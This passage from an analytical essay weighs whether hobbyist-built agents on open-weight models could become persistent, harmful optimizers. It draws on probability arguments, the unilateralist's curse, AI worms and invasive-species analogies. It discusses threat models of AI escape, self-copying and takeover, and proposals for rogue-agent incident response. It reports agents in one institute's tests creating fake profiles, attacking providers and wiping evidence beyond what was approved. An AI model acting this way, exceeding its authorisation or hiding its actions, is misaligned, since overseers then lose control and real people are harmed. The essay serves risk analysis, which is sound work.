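The first three steps are fairly well supported. The parts are free, and ChaosGPT's builder shows that someone will give an agent a destructive goal, even if only to make a video. The fourth step is harder to assess because it combines three claims: that a persistent agent will exist, that it will also be capable of serious harm, and that it will overcome defenders who have better models and more computers. For example, a program that posts an insult every hour for a year may be persistent in a loose sense, but it isn't very capable and hasn't overcome any defenders.

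### The probability of at least one success

Let N be the number of builders and p the probability that any one of them produces a persistent optimizer. Each builder fails with probability 1 − p. If the builders' results are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Builders | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 |
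|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Over 99.99% |

When p is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on N × p, the expected number of successes. That chance is nearly 100% when the expected number is 10 and about 10% when it is 0.1.

Nobody knows the number of builders, N, or the chance that any one of them produces a persistent optimizer, p. N could be anywhere from dozens to tens of thousands. If p is one in 10,000, the chance that at least one builder produces a persistent optimizer is 0.5% with 50 builders and 99% with 50,000. p is even less certain than N because it depends on both what fraction of builders want a persistent optimizer and what fraction of those can make one work. If one builder in 100 wants one and one in 100 of those succeeds, p is one in 10,000.

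### Shared models and shared failures

The formula assumes that each builder succeeds or fails independently of the others. Hobbyists' agents don't fit this assumption, because many use the same few uncensored models and scaffolds. *Agents of Chaos* reports scheduling failures in OpenClaw, for example, and a fault like this or its fix can affect everyone who uses the scaffold.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that current open-weight models can hold a goal for months at all, in any scaffold a hobbyist could write. If they can, each of 10,000 builders has a one in 1,000 chance of success. If they can't, everyone fails. The probability of at least one success is then

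0.10 × [1 − (1 − 0.001)^10,000] ≈ 10%

A million builders would not raise it above 10%. Each builder's average chance in this example is one in 10,000, and putting that average into the original formula would give 63%.

The expected number of successes is one in both calculations. With independent builders, the actual number would usually be zero, one or two. With shared models, it would be zero about nine times out of ten and around ten otherwise. So if one hobbyist's agent kept working for months, others would probably follow soon. Years of failure would also be less reassuring than they seem, because the failures could all have the same cause, which a new model could remove.

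The 10% limit applies only to current models. If each of five successive generations had an independent 10% chance of being good enough, there would be a 41% chance that at least one was. Successive generations aren't independent either, but models have been improving, so later ones should have a better chance.

Better models may also do more than extra builders to improve the most goal-directed agent. If persistence followed a bell curve, the most persistent of 10,000 agents would on average be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the most persistent of a million would be about 4.9 above it. Multiplying the number of builders by 100 would therefore improve the top agent about as much as a new model that made every agent one standard deviation more persistent. Persistence may not follow a bell curve, however, and if a few builders are far more skilled or determined than the rest,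 the top agent would stand out more.

### Mistaken builders and malicious ones

The same formula describes a problem that can arise even when everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group in which each person can take an action that affects everybody. Each person estimates the action's value to the common good and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the highest estimate determines whether the action happens, regardless of the average. Because the estimates contain random errors, somebody may overrate a harmful action enough to take it.

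In one of their examples, the action's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

The paper's historical cases include Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many people could have introduced rabbits, and one person's misjudgment was enough to cause this damage.

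MJ Rathbun's builder, who claims to have wanted to help scientific software, may be a small modern example. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position follow a "principle of conformity" and become less willing to act alone. For instance, they might hold a vote, or act only if they think most of the others who could act would approve. But the proposal depends on people recognizing their situation, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that they may not know the others exist. Hobbyists working alone at home are often unaware of each other.

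The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues largely concede this, since many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. One of their explanations is that the outcomes of such actions may be correlated, so that history would amount to one lucky bet on science and innovation rather than thousands of separate successes. The objection is a good reason not to discourage all independent work on open models, but it gives little reason to think that somebody is less likely to release a harmful agent.

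The Center for AI Safety presents ChaosGPT as an example of the unilateralist's curse. That stretches the idea, which concerns well-meaning people who misjudge the common good. Someone who asks an AI to cause severe harm hasn't made that mistake, and a norm for well-meaning people wouldn't restrain them. The Center also acknowledges that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons. ChaosGPT is therefore evidence that someone will make such a request, but whether the request would be enough to cause severe harm depends on the Center's assumption that someone will one day build an AI capable of it.

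*The vulnerable world hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) better fits people who want destruction. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated if the world still has limited ability to prevent crimes, weak global governance and a wide range of human motives. That range includes an "apocalyptic residual" of people and states that would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. This small group would be enough if a technology were sufficiently destructive and easy to use. One of Bostrom's examples is home biology equipment that lets anyone with basic training kill millions.

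A home-built agent would be such a technology only if it could do comparable damage when used by ordinary people, and no known agent has come close. Bostrom's hypothesis explains why a few malicious builders could matter a great deal once a technology is dangerous enough, but it is not evidence that open-weight agents are that dangerous.

Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, accepts that the hypothesis deserves serious discussion and proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual through deradicalization. This lowers p in the formula, but how much it helps depends on the expected number of successes. Halving that number cuts the probability of at least one success from 9.5% to 4.9% if it starts at 0.1, but only from about 99.995% to 99.3% if it starts at ten.

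Ćirković also proposes mapping future technology to identify dangerous inventions in advance. For AI agents, a warning that the next generation of open-weight models could keep pursuing a destructive goal for months might be more useful than deradicalizing builders, because no builder can succeed without a capable enough model.

### Selection for attention

A large number of builders matters less if most of them aren't trying to make an effective agent. No study has measured how hobbyists choose which agents to copy or improve, but the available cases suggest that they strongly favor agents that attract attention. ChaosGPT became famous without making progress towards any of its goals. A video of an agent quietly gaining access to one company's accounts over six months would probably attract little attention, and publishing it might get the builder arrested.

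Spore.fun made popularity an explicit condition of reproduction. An agent could have a child only if traders valued its token highly enough, and it didn't need to finish any useful work.

There may be a similar pattern among people. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) observes that many people who succeed greatly through their mental abilities, such as writers and comedians, do so by displaying those abilities to an audience. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make choices about the world, less often become extremely rich or famous. Grace offers this as evidence that intelligence may be less useful for gaining power than people assume. It could also mean that hobbyists who want recognition get more of it from an agent that sounds menacing than from one that works.

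Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in a paper that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that it usually favours selfish ones. AI agents that deceive people and gain power might therefore outcompete more cooperative ones. But the competition he describes is mainly between companies and between militaries, which need their systems to work. A hobbyist can share an agent's persona file because the agent fails in an amusing way.

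Even so, selection for attention is only partly reassuring. Notoriety can shorten how long an agent runs, as it probably did with MJ Rathbun, so the agents that last longest may be ones nobody writes about. An agent built for spectacle can also hurt people if it finds that harassing them gets the most views.

Hobbyists also rely on companies for the most important part of their agents, the model. These companies want their models to finish long jobs for paying customers. Air and colleagues point out that leading developers are training models to be more autonomous and to pursue long-term goals. Some of this ability eventually reaches open-weight models, so someone who only wants to make an entertaining video in 2027 could end up with a much more persistent agent than ChaosGPT's builder had, without trying to.

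### How much persistence and ability would be enough

Grace also questions how goal-directed an AI has to be to cause a disaster. A perfect maximizer would always take whatever action best served its goal, so it would have a reason to seize almost any resource. No physical system can always find the best action, because the calculations would be impossibly large. Real systems are goal-directed to different degrees, with thermostats near the low end and people well above them.

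Grace calls systems near the lower end "weak pseudo-agents". These make an outcome more likely without looking for new ways to achieve it or changing themselves to pursue it more consistently. Grace imagines one made from a huge number of fixed responses, which could run someone's social media presence reliably without ever becoming more ambitious. A hobbyist's agent meant to make an account widely read could work much like this. It might post for years, but it would fail the test for a persistent optimizer if the site blocked it, because it wouldn't look for another way to reach readers.

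Grace expects the market to favour moderate agents over relentless ones. Users want a system that gets things done, but one that pursues a badly worded goal too hard will cause expensive side effects. Grace compares this with employers, who often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

This is a good argument about typical products, but the argument from many builders is about the exceptions. A builder who wants to cause harm, or doesn't care about it, has no reason to prefer a moderate agent. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that Grace's objections either have answers in existing work or disappear if the case for AI risk changes slightly. Assuming a deliberate builder is one such change, and it removes at least the objection about incentives.

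Grace's objection about scale still applies. Whether AI systems could take control from people depends on how much thinking they do altogether, and on how much of it they direct towards taking control. Grace suggests that they probably couldn't if their combined capability were only slightly greater than that of the mathematician John von Neumann, but probably could if it matched that of a million modern civilizations.

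One brilliant participant has a limited effect on a project as large as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Even with von Neumann's help, the work took about 100,000 people several years. One agent running on a home computer does very little thinking by comparison, however faithfully it keeps its goal. To do work on that scale, the agent would have to copy itself widely, recruit people or find a shortcut that needs little labour.

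Whether one persistent agent is enough depends on its goal. One agent is enough to harass a person for months, since the work consists of small, separate steps. It may be enough to steal data from a badly protected organization. A takeover would take more than a single persistent agent.

### Attackers and defenders

Attackers are usually said to have the advantage because a defender has to protect every weak point, while an attacker needs to find only one. Persistence adds to this advantage. If each break-in attempt had an independent one in 1,000 chance of working, an agent that made 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. But the attempts can all fail for the same reason, for example if the agent doesn't know how to exploit any of a company's flaws.

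Defenders also have an advantage, because once one of them finds a flaw, the software's developer can send a repair to everyone. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) writes that cyberattacks already cost trillions of dollars a year, but considers the damage largely manageable because defenders often find and repair flaws at least as early as attackers find them. Sourbut distinguishes four types of rogue activity. AI systems have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own, while full escape and infiltrating an organization as an insider are still hypothetical.

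A worm released in 1988 supports both sides. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) recounts how Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers. Within a day it had infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time, and some institutions disconnected themselves for days. One person's program was enough to cause a crisis, even though it had no long-term goal. But the crisis passed and led to the creation of a dedicated emergency response team.

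Azhar thinks today's worms are more of a problem than Morris' worm because AI models can draw on vast knowledge of networks and software and decide how to use it. Morris' worm could exploit only the weaknesses he had chosen. Researchers built a prototype AI worm on a freely downloadable model in an isolated virtual environment. David Lie of the University of Toronto told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly.

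Defenders should usually have the better models, since open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, and by more in hacking. They also have far more computers. These advantages protect a large company with a security team much better than the owner of an old router that no longer gets updates. An agent would therefore only have to find weak defenders to keep running, though it would have to beat strong ones to take over anything important.

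A comparison with invasive species fits this second, more modest aim. *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) makes it in response to the Hugging Face attack, which it presents as a sign that an AI escape could be coming. The rabbits Austin released in Australia found food and bred faster than people could remove them. By analogy, an agent would not have to defeat defenders if removing every copy were more trouble than tolerating them.

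The comparison also has limits. Rabbits can live on grass, while an agent needs computers with enough memory, and their owners can switch them off. A software company can repair the same flaw on millions of machines with one update, but Australian farmers had no comparably fast way to cut off the rabbits' food. Rabbits were also already known to breed in the wild elsewhere, whereas nobody knows whether an AI agent could copy itself faster than people shut it down. The comparison is therefore more useful for picturing a long-running nuisance than for estimating how likely one is.

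If an agent did spread widely, defenders might need new tools. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes two proposals by Vermeer. One is a "hunter/killer" AI that would search for and destroy rogue agents. The other is "digital vermin", programs that would spread rapidly and compete with a rogue agent for computing resources, exposing it or slowing it down. Both are hypothetical, and Vermeer is unsure whether the vermin could compete effectively.

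A hunter/killer AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as the agent it was hunting, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. A rogue agent can break into machines without permission, but a company or government would need the owners' consent or a change in the law to do the same. It would also have to trust its own agent to stop afterwards. Defenders may therefore be unable to use everything their better models can do.

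Shutting down the infrastructure an agent depends on might also fail, because the agent could stay inactive while people, under pressure to restore normal services, switched everything back on. Such a shutdown would be excessive for a single home-built agent, because closing its accounts or seizing its computer would normally stop it once someone had identified it.

### Persistent people with obedient tools

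Someone determined to do harm doesn't need a persistent agent, because they can be persistent themselves. A stalker can ask an uncensored model for a new abusive message every morning, notice when the victim changes phone number and tell the model what to try next. The model has to work for only a few minutes at a time. A count of potential attackers should therefore include everyone who has a harmful aim and the patience to pursue it, whether or not they know how to build an agent that runs alone.

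Grace argues that a person using AI tools may do nearly as well as an AI agent on large, important tasks. An agent's main advantages are speed and keeping the final goal in view at every step, which matter most when a task requires many quick decisions. A person making one large decision has time to stop and consult a tool.

Some commentators take a similar view of the 2026 incidents. In *Rogue AI*, Furze (2026) mentions an Asia-Pacific government that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. Furze argues that neither this case nor the other recent ones involved a rogue AI, and considers that a reason to worry. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agents in one case involving Anthropic "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do."

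That description fits some cases less well than others. Fortune also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model creating fake profiles, attacking service providers and wiping the evidence during its tests. The institute called some of the activity "sustained" and said it was directed at real people and organizations. People had started the tests, but the agents went well beyond what the institute had approved. Air and colleagues similarly treat people who deliberately release self-copying agents as a separate threat from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative.

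The two kinds of persistence can also combine. A person might restart an agent whenever it gets stuck, replace its model when a better one comes out and pay its bills. The agent would fail the test for a persistent optimizer because it needs prompting, but its victims would notice little difference. The agent's own persistence would start to matter if the person stopped helping or wanted to pursue a thousand victims at once.
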